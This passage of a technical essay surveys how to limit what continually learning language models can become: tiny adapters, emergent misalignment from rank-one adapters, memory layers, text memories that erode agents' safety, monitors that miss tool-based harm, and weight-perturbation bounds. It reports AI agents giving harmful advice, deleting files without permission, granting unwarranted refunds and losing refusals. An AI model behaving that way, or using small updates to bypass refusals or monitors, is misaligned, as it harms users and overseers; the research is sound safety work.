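Repeated merging also means that removing the latest adapter doesn't restore the original model. In one experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the researchers merged a misaligned adapter into its base model, then attached a fresh adapter and trained it on good examples. Removing the fresh adapter would restore the misaligned model. An online learner that merges after every cycle has the same problem, and its changes accumulate. If it merged a rank-one update at each checkpoint, at Composer's pace of about 1,750 checkpoints a year, the total change could reach rank 1,750 within a year. Some systems merge only adapters that pass a test, which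 filters these changes but doesn't make them removable.

### Thirteen parameters

A rank-one adapter for a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns has *d* + *k* parameters. Llama3-8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers. Adapting all seven takes 81,920 parameters per layer and about 2.6 million in all, which Morris and colleagues report as 3 million. This is only 0.03% of the model, but they wanted to know how much smaller an adapter could be.

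Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix. This writes *W* approximately as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where the columns of *V* are the input directions that *W* stretches most, the columns of *U* are the directions it sends them to, and Σ lists the stretching factors. TinyLoRA then adds

Δ*W* = *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

The matrices *P*ᵢ are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers *v*ᵢ, and many weight matrices can share the same ones.

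Limiting the number of trainable parameters, even to a single number *v*, doesn't limit how far the weights move. Suppose *W* has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that *U* and *V* are identity matrices, and *P* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). With *v* = 0.1, the update has rows (0, 0.3) and (0.1, 0). With *v* = 10, it has rows (0, 30) and (10, 0), which is much larger than *W*. If every matrix in the network shares *v*, this one number changes all of them.

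Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

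They attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which concerns only whether the attempt succeeded. Supervised training on written solutions also pushes the model to reproduce each author's phrasing and layout.

Part of the gain on GSM8K may reflect how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers. In another set of experiments in the paper, which used a different setup, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to only 91.8%. But the improvement was clear on harder problems, where average accuracy across six math benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

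Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of what full training achieves. Morris and colleagues expect that trillion-parameter models may be trainable for many tasks with just a handful of parameters. If so, a fixed cap on adapter size becomes a weaker restriction as base models grow. Llama models needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for equal performance, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. One possible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

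Very small adapters have one safety advantage, because a developer can test settings across their whole range before release, which is impossible with 2.6 million parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues tuned TinyLoRA adapters on ten models without computing gradients. Their program tried values, counted the problems each version solved, and used a statistical model to choose what to try next. With up to four parameters, this generally matched or beat reinforcement learning. They also kept each parameter within an interval around zero, the value at which the adapter leaves the base model unchanged. With one parameter and a fixed interval, a developer could test a thousand evenly spaced settings before release and let the online learner choose only among those.

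### Broad misalignment from a rank-one adapter

Harmful changes can fit in an equally small adapter. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication when asked about topics unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states during training.

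Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust the phenomenon is. They trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions as training went on. The share of answers that a judging model rated as misaligned rose steeply, so the basic result held up. They then alternated between training on bad and good advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. They also found no consistent jump in the adapter's weights when the model's behavior changed.

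Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier work may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is. They question claims about its permanence and internal signature but do not deny that it occurs. A later batch of data can misalign a model again, so the developer of an online learner still needs to test it after every update. Rao and colleagues got no strong signal from StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, because the misaligned model's answers to harmful questions had hardly changed. The refusal tests used in research on frozen layers could therefore miss the problem entirely.

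Lowering an adapter's rank does not reliably prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of several ranks. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the weights on the same data kept the share near zero. This pattern is specific to that model and dataset. The 7B and 14B versions gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank, and full training on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned.

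Other experiments found different relationships between rank and misalignment. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. Misalignment peaked near rank 50, but the rates were only about 2% and most of the effect came from two questions. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that misalignment in Gemma3-4B rose steadily with rank. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

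Cundy and Drake and Eberstadt offer similar explanations for why a tighter limit could make things worse. A low-rank adapter may have too little room to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. But the base model already has an internal direction associated with a malicious persona, which is somewhat inclined to write insecure code. Amplifying that direction is an easy way to fit the data, but it also changes answers on every other subject.

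To test whether the direction causes the behavior, Drake and Eberstadt added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But blocking the direction doesn't always reduce misalignment. When they steered the model away from it during full training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

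### What a low-rank adapter can express

A frozen base may seem to set an outer limit on what the combined model can become. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that, given enough rank, it often sets none. The reason is that the ranks of adapters in successive layers add up. With two layers and no nonlinear function between them, the change in the network's overall matrix is

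(*W*₂ + Δ*W*₂)(*W*₁ + Δ*W*₁) − *W*₂*W*₁ = Δ*W*₂(*W*₁ + Δ*W*₁) + *W*₂Δ*W*₁

If each adapter has rank at most *R*, so does each term on the right, and their sum can have rank 2*R*. For instance, suppose *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the target doubles the first coordinate and triples the second. A rank-one adapter in the first layer can do the doubling, and another in the second layer can do the tripling.

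Zeng and Lee's main theorem concerns fully connected networks with ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The frozen network has *L* layers, the target network has a smaller or equal number *K*, and both have width *D*. The proof assigns *M* = ⌊*L*/*K*⌋ frozen layers to each target layer. Suppose the matrices meet a mild condition of invertibility, which random ones satisfy with probability 1. Then adapters of rank *R* exist that make the frozen network equal the target on every input in a bounded region, provided that

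*R* ≥ maxᵢ rank(target matrix *i* − product of the frozen matrices assigned to it) / *M*

The rank of a *D* × *D* matrix is at most *D*, so *R* ≥ *D*/*M* is always enough. For example, adapters of rank 100 can make a frozen network with 40 layers of width 1,000 match any 4-layer network of that width. The adapters have 8 million parameters, twice as many as the target and a fifth as many as the frozen network. The frozen network can even be random, so freezing it guarantees nothing about the function that the whole system computes.

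The theorem is much less informative about the small adapters that developers normally use. If the target is as deep as the frozen network, *M* is 1 and the required rank may be the full width. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Zeng and Lee prove that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to turn one model into another of the same size. For an embedding size of 4,096, that is rank 2,048. Their transformers lack the skip connections that real ones have, and the proofs also let training adjust the bias terms (constants added in each layer). The proofs show only that suitable adapters exist, not that gradient updates will find them.

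Adapters below the required rank cannot match some targets. In the purely linear case, if the adapters' combined rank is R, the smallest possible error is the (R+1)th largest singular value of the difference between target and base. This limit depends on how far the target is from the base in weight space, not on whether the target is harmful. A rank-one adapter can therefore produce a dangerous model that differs from the base in one direction, but may be unable to produce a harmless one that differs in a thousand.

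Zeng and Lee show that if the first layer of a random network is frozen, training the later layers cannot make the network exactly match even a one-layer target. An adapter that spans all the layers avoids this limit because it can also change the first layer.

### Stored information and selected behavior

An adapter's size limits how much information it can store. An adapter made of thirteen bfloat16 numbers holds 208 bits, enough for 26 letters of plain text, so it cannot memorize a customer's confidential report. By contrast, a rank-one adapter for Llama3-8B takes up about 5 megabytes, enough to store the text of several novels.

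Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned small storage into a guarantee about performance. Suppose an update takes *C* bits to write down, and the developer measures its accuracy on *m* training prompts with *n* sampled answers each. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution is at least

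measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*]

For example, with 5,000 bits, 456,285 prompts, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05, the subtracted margin is about 7 percentage points. With 6 million bits, it exceeds 200 points, so the guarantee is useless. Zhu and colleagues trained compressed TinyLoRA adapters for a 4-billion-parameter model and proved guaranteed accuracies 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. An ordinary rank-one LoRA gave no useful bound.

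The formula works for any score between 0 and 1, so a developer could replace accuracy with a rating of harmlessness. That would bound the model's behavior, but a margin of 7 points is far too wide for a harm whose rate must stay below one in 100,000. The bound also fails when users start asking for different things. A developer who can collect 10,000 fresh test prompts doesn't need a small adapter, because testing on those prompts would give a margin of about one point for an update of any size.

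Limiting how much an adapter can store is a poor way to limit the model's behavior, because the base model already contains so much knowledge. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is an internal score that is normally −7. The probability is about 0.0009. An adapter that adds 10 to the score raises the probability to 0.95. The adapter needs to store only one number, since the knowledge in the harmful answer was already in the base model.

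Morris and colleagues suggest that something similar explains their math results. The model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style, such as by making its solutions longer. Work on emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning draws on what is already in the model. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, link the behavior to features inside the model that represent personas. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. A small adapter may be unable to teach a model how to make a weapon, but if the base model learned this in pretraining and was later trained only to refuse, an adapter of a few bytes may be enough to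 make it answer again.

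## Confining learning to memory

A developer can freeze every original weight and let the system learn only by changing a memory. A text memory holds notes, examples or reusable procedures that the system writes and later reads as part of its input. A memory layer is a large table of trainable numbers inside the neural network, and each update changes only a few of its rows. Both confine learning to a small, known part of the system, but people can read only the text memory.

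### One cycle with a text memory

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple text memory. Suppose an agent has to find a customer's oldest order in an online shop. A program converts the request into a vector, finds the past tasks with the most similar vectors, and copies their notes into the model's instructions. After the agent finishes, a language model judges whether it succeeded, without access to the right answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. It records them as notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content, such as advice to check the last page of the order history. The program adds these notes to the memory for use in later tasks.

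On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. But when the judge labels a failure as a success, the agent stores bad advice as a proven strategy.

### One cycle with a memory layer

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one middle layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both vectors. To read the table, the layer turns a token's internal state into a query and selects the 32 keys whose dot products with the query are largest. It does this four times in parallel. The softmax function converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the selected values. If it selected only two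 slots, with dot products 2 and 1, the weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27, and values of 4 and 0 would average to 2.92. Raising the second value to 2 would raise the average to 3.46.

To write, the method first has to choose which slots to change. It counts how often a batch of new data selects each slot, and compares this with a background set *B* of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text:

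score of slot *i* = (share of the new batch's selections that went to *i*) × ln[(|*B*| + 1) / (number of background batches that selected *i* + 1)]

A slot that receives 4% of the selections and appears in 999 background batches scores 0.04 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00004. A slot that receives 1% of the selections and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.01 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.046. The formula therefore gives higher scores to slots specific to the new fact than to those the model uses for general purposes such as grammar. The method applies a gradient update to the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

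Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions. Scores, which measure overlap with the correct answers, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory updates. The sparse method taught the new facts at least as well as the other two. It used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports minimal forgetting in models given memory layers after pretraining, while full fine-tuning severely damaged math reasoning.

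Sparse updates also bound changes to the model's output. The keys and all other weights are frozen, so if no token in a conversation selects a changed slot, the model's output probabilities are exactly the same as before. An operator could verify this by logging the selections. But a thousand updates of 500 slots each could change up to half the table, and each token selects up to 128 slots, so few conversations may avoid every changed slot. Nothing limits how far a value can move, either. Lin and colleagues tested factual learning and general abilities, but not refusal. Harmful requests may rely on slots that ordinary text rarely selects, and the formula leaves those slots open to change. Adding refusals to the background set might protect those slots.

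### Reading, deleting and separating entries

Notes in a text memory are readable and easy to delete. Each note can also carry a record of who supplied it and when, and software can restrict it to one user's sessions. Deleting notes can reduce unsafe behavior. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), models behaved unsafely much less often when researchers tested them without the memory that earlier interactions had shaped.

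Deletion becomes harder once a system writes new notes from old ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe Spark, their company's memory product. Spark keeps separate stores, each with its own access rules, and creates new notes by generalizing over clusters of existing ones. If one of the originals was false, deleting it may leave its influence in the generalization. An operator would need a record of which notes each new one was based on. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns more generally that turning an experience into a strategy or procedure can change its provenance, authority, scope and recoverability.

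Updates to a memory layer are partly reversible. The 500 values changed in one update take up about 1 megabyte at 16 bits per number, so a developer could easily save the old values and restore them. However, if later updates changed some of the same slots, restoring the old values would undo part of those updates too. A reviewer also could not tell from the numbers which updates to reverse.

### Why a frozen model can behave differently

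A frozen network computes a fixed function of its input, but the retrieved memory is part of that input:

output = *f*(request, retrieved memory)

Even a limit that forbids any change to a model's weights allows large changes in its behavior. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes files without permission once in 1,000 attempts. After a user approves one cleanup, it stores the note "this user doesn't want to confirm deletions", and now it deletes without asking nine times in ten. The bad outcome has become 900 times more likely, though the weights haven't changed.

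A text memory's influence is still limited, because a note can only make the model do what the same text in a prompt would. Tests with hostile prompts therefore help show what hostile memories could do, but they cannot cover every possible note, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different notes of 1,000 tokens. A note that one user prompted can also harm someone else months later, even though that person never saw it. A memory layer's influence is not limited to what text could achieve, because training can set its values to vectors that no prompt would produce.

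### Experiments with growing memories

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent's own learning produces. They tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully produced such code 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter of attempts it neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in usable harmful code.

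In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without memory, but with these histories they acted unsafely in about 72% of cases on average. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. These histories were artificial, but a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service showed how an agent could acquire such a history on its own. The agent's safety was stable until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with success.

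Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build a memory of workflows from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely, before and after it gained this memory. The researchers tested web agents on BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench, and simulated household robots on SafeAgentBench.

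| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 57 → 64 | 21 → 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 35 → 38 | 30 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 40 → 43 | 25 → 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 46 → 51 | 25 → 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 52 → 54 | 20 → 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56 → 58 | 20 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 57 → 58 | 16 → 21 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the content of the notes, which describe how to complete tasks and almost never when to stop. Some of the increase, however, came from agents that had previously failed for reasons such as bad formatting and could now carry out the harmful task. In a version of the experiment where memory grew during use, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%. It rose only to 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with equally long system instructions, so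 longer prompts alone didn't explain the result.

An agent's safety record can also worsen simply because its work becomes more sensitive. To control for this, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, saved copies of an agent's memory at intervals and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved entry. In a simulated medical office, a violation might be an assistant including one diabetic patient's records in its reply to another. Violation rates in simulated offices reached roughly 30% to 50% with memory systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, with short-term memory. The researchers had chosen requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are a poor guide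 to ordinary use, but violations showed the same upward trend at lower rates when requests were sampled randomly.

Newer models show the problem too. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The learning agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests, while their non-learning counterparts failed none. These figures exaggerate the effect of learning because an automated search had looked for tests that only the learning agent failed. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the learning agents failed 32% and the non-learning agents 24%. Learning also raised the completion rate on the final tests from 36% to 47%, so a developer would have a commercial reason to accept the added risk.

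### Limits on the memory itself

These experiments suggest limiting how much memory the agent reads at once, as well as how much it stores. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more entries made GPT-4o less safe, even though each entry was harmless. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results favor retrieving recent, narrowly relevant entries over searching broadly. Such a limit also removes some of the benefit of memory.

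Repeatedly summarizing a model's memory saves space but can ruin the memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They had the model update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles together, it still solved them all. They recommend keeping the original records and summarizing only selectively. This advice conflicts with a strict cap on storage because original records take more space, and they may also contain more private information.

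Rules on when an agent may write to memory determine when an experience can become a lasting lesson. In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, the agent could write only after a conversation had ended and it had learned whether it succeeded. If it failed and received no correction, it could record what to avoid but could not assert an untested solution. These rules stop an agent from saving a confident guess in the middle of a task, but they don't help if the feedback rewards harm, as in the refund case. *TAME* (2026) adds an evaluator that screens memories for trustworthiness as well as usefulness. Limiting how much one user can contribute would address the deliberate flooding of a shared memory store.

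If each memory records its source, the program can treat a company policy differently from a customer's assertion. Without that record, both appear as similar text in the context window. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules. This reduced the rate at which the coding agent successfully produced harmful code from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Software that withholds an unsuitable note limits the agent more firmly than an instruction to read the note skeptically.

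Expiry dates address notes that were once true but are now outdated. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters followed an outdated note over an authoritative tool 19% of the time, while models with 1.7 to 8 billion almost never did. Larger models may not solve the problem in messier settings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an email assistant that used an old postal code from memory although the current thread contained a correction. Expiry dates can also remove safety lessons, so a developer should keep permanent prohibitions outside the store. Filling the store with refusals is a poor substitute, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it reduced unsafe behavior but also led the agents to refuse harmless tasks.

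A monitor can also check retrieved entries before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught 97% to 98% of violations in two simulated offices, but judging from its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without memory.

### Easier to audit, but perhaps less capable

Reading an agent's memory is less useful if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what the memory contains. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced summarized lessons with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols. Performance often barely changed, even in some cases where removing the lessons reduced it. Agents relied much more on the content of full records of past tasks. An auditor who reads a sensible summary may therefore learn little about why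 the agent acts as it does. The comparison with longer system instructions in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* rules out length as the cause of unsafe behavior, but these results suggest that some of the effect may come from the mere presence of a section presented as past experience, whatever it contains.

An agent can call a stored tool without reasoning about its contents, so a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may miss harm the tool causes. One tool in Das and colleagues' experiments removed private details only if the agent asked it to. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% after changes to tools. A reviewer can still inspect a tool's code.

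Text memory may lose out commercially to learning in the weights, even if it is easier to audit. Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that notes let a model recombine abilities it already has, whereas learning in the weights could form new abstractions. He cites Hope, an experimental model design whose parts update at different speeds. Models that learned two rare languages in succession from context alone largely forgot the first, but adding several such parts nearly restored their ability in it. Lin and colleagues also doubt that retrieval will be enough for skills such as coding, where it is hard to identify the relevant past experience.

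Text memory can still produce large gains. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on banking tasks from 25% to 40%, even though the model could already search all the bank's policy documents. Each task appeared four times, so the gain partly reflects how well the agent remembered corrections to the same task. The notes also helped a different model, so a company can keep them when it changes models. The advantage may shrink over longer periods. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 full control of its memory, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68% by step 400.

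Cost may matter as much as ability. Providers keep models cheap by processing many users' requests together, and Knoche notes that this is harder when each user has different weights. He expects weight-based learning to appear first where many users can share one update, as they do with Composer. Private preferences and company procedures could then remain in text while general skills go into shared weights. The most personal information would still be easy to delete, but the shared weight updates, which affect the most people, would be the hardest changes to read.

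## How far outputs can move when weights move

Changes to weights are hard to interpret, but a developer can easily measure how far the weights have moved from the reference model. If a small movement could change the outputs only slightly, the developer could limit an update's effects without understanding it. Mathematicians have proved bounds on how much the outputs can change when the weights move a given distance. These bounds are useful for shallow networks and for updates to the last layer alone, but for deep networks they are usually far too large to be informative.

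### Following a change through the layers

A standard result comes from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017), which uses it to study how well networks perform on new data. The network has *d* layers. Layer *i* multiplies its input by a matrix *W*ᵢ, and every layer except the last then applies ReLU. An update adds a matrix *U*ᵢ to each *W*ᵢ. The network's input has length at most *B*, and ‖*W*‖ is the spectral norm of *W*.

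Suppose the old and new networks process the same input, and let Δᵢ be the distance between their vectors at layer *i*. The next layer can increase this distance in two ways. It stretches the existing difference by a factor of at most ‖*W*ᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖*U*ᵢ₊₁‖. It also creates a new difference, because *U*ᵢ₊₁ acts on the old network's vector, whose length is at most *B* times the product of the earlier norms. ReLU cannot make matters worse, since replacing negative numbers with zero never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart. Therefore

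Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ (‖*W*ᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖*U*ᵢ₊₁‖) Δᵢ + ‖*U*ᵢ₊₁‖ × *B* × ‖*W*₁‖ × … × ‖*W*ᵢ‖

Both networks start from the same input, so Δ₀ = 0. Neyshabur and colleagues then assume that no layer changes by more than a fraction 1/*d* of its own norm, which means ‖*U*ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖*W*ᵢ‖/*d*. Each layer then multiplies the existing difference by at most (1 + 1/*d*)‖*W*ᵢ‖. Over *d* layers, the factors 1 + 1/*d* multiply to less than *e* ≈ 2.718, and the result is

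change in output ≤ *e* × *B* × (‖*W*₁‖ × … × ‖*W*_d‖) × (‖*U*₁‖/‖*W*₁‖ + … + ‖*U*_d‖/‖*W*_d‖)

The limit adds the relative changes across layers but multiplies the layers' norms. Suppose *B* is 1 and an update changes every layer by 0.1%. With 10 layers of norm 1, the output moves by at most 2.718 × 1 × 0.01, or about 0.03. With 10 layers of norm 2, the product of the norms is 1,024 and the limit is about 28. With 32 layers of norm 2, the limit is about 370 million.

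For a language model, these outputs are logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into a probability for each token. If no logit moves by more than 0.03, a token's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1.06, but over a reply of 100 tokens these factors can compound to several hundred. If logits can move by 28, a token can go from almost impossible to almost certain.

Solving the inequality exactly removes the factor *e* and gives a limit of *B* times the difference between the product of all the (‖*W*ᵢ‖ + ‖*U*ᵢ‖) and the product of all the ‖*W*ᵢ‖. This doesn't require the changes to be small. The three limits fall to about 0.01, 10, and 140 million, but the last is still too large to be useful, so the factor *e* is not the main problem.

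An online learner also has to measure the change from a fixed reference model, not from the previous checkpoint. For a 32-layer model, Neyshabur and colleagues' condition allows each layer to change by about 3.1% in total. If every update moved the weights by 0.1% in the same direction, they would reach that limit after 31 updates, or less than a week at Composer's pace.

Limiting each weight separately gives a far weaker guarantee than limiting the spectral norm. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) proves a bound based on the largest change in any single weight. Under this bound, the output of a network with ten hidden layers, a width of 1,000 throughout and no weight larger than 1 could move by up to about 10⁴⁰ times that change. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers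 whose weights stay within a bounded set, and the constants for the separate components again multiply.

### What freezing does to the formula

Freezing a layer sets its *U*ᵢ to zero, which removes its term from the sum but leaves its norm in the product. In the 32-layer example, freezing all layers but one lowers the limit from 370 million to about 12 million. Adding five more frozen layers of norm 2 would raise it back to about 370 million, because 2⁵ = 32. An adapter that spans every layer keeps every term in the sum, even though the base weights never change.

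Frozen layers affect how far the output moves when another layer's weights change. The layers before the changed one determine the length of the vector it receives, and the layers after it can stretch the resulting difference. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) describe this as a link between input sensitivity, which is how much the output moves when only the input changes, and weight sensitivity, which is how much it moves when only the weights change. The network's sensitivity to the weights in its first half depends on how sensitive the second half is to its own input.

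Researchers express both as a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change that caused it. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. If the first half of a network has constant 3 and the second half has constant 4, a small change to the input can grow by a factor of at most 12.

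Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, use the same reasoning to define a distance for whole networks. A change in an early layer counts for more if the layers after it are more sensitive. The distance was designed to keep training stable as networks grow, but a developer could also use it to divide a fixed budget of change among layers. Its guarantee covers the immediate effect of a very small update and is less informative about a large one.

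### When only the last layer changes

The bound is much better if an update changes only the last layer and that layer is linear. Let *z* be the vector that reaches it. The layers below are frozen, so *z* is the same before and after the update, and the change in the logits is

(*W* + *U*)*z* − *Wz* = *Uz*

Doubling the update exactly doubles its effect, and the effects of successive updates add. The length of the change in the logits is at most ‖*U*‖ times the length of *z*, and an update reaches this limit when *z* lies in the direction it stretches most. The developer can easily measure the length of *z* on each request instead of estimating it from the norms of the lower layers. If *z* has length 10 and ‖*U*‖ is 0.003, no logit can move by more than 0.03, however deep the network is. Engineers use the same simplification in some flight controllers, which adapt only their last layer during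 flight.

Updating only the last layer gives this precision but limits what the model can learn, because the update can only combine the features in *z* differently. Such an update can still be unsafe. If ‖*U*‖ is 1 instead of 0.003, a logit can move by 10, which in most cases is enough to change which of two tokens is more likely.

### How large a change must be to flip an answer

The same mathematics can give the smallest update that could change a particular answer. The margin is the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. An update must close this gap before a different answer can come out on top. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that any update that flips the answer satisfies

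margin ≤ √2 × weight sensitivity × size of the update

The size of the update is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The factor √2 appears because the most efficient update lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount. For the last layer, the weight sensitivity is the length of *z*. If that length is 10 and the margin is 4, the update must have size at least 4 / (1.414 × 10), or about 0.28. An update of this size closes the margin by moving the leading token's row of weights by 0.2 against the direction of *z* and the runner-up's row by 0.2 along it, which lowers the first logit by 2 and raises the second by 2.

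*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives margin bounds when every weight can move by at most ε. If only the last layer changes, the margin can shrink by at most 2ε times the sum of the entries of that layer's input *z*, which are never negative because of the activation functions used. With *z* = (3, 1, 0, 2) and ε = 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most 1.2. For an earlier layer, the bound also includes a product over the later layers, so it has the same weakness as Neyshabur and colleagues' bound.

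A margin bound suits a classifier, which always reports its highest-scoring class. But a language model usually draws its tokens at random, so its behavior can get much worse before the most likely token changes. Suppose a reply can begin with one of two tokens, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance, and the refusal token's logit is 4 higher. The chance of compliance is then about 1.8%. An update that halves the margin raises that chance to about 12%, although refusal is still likelier. The bound also applies to only one input, so a developer would have to recalculate it for every request that matters.

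Evans and Tanner also found an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer. Suppose the layer receives a vector *z*, and its output must move by a vector δ for the network to give the new answer. The smallest change that achieves this is

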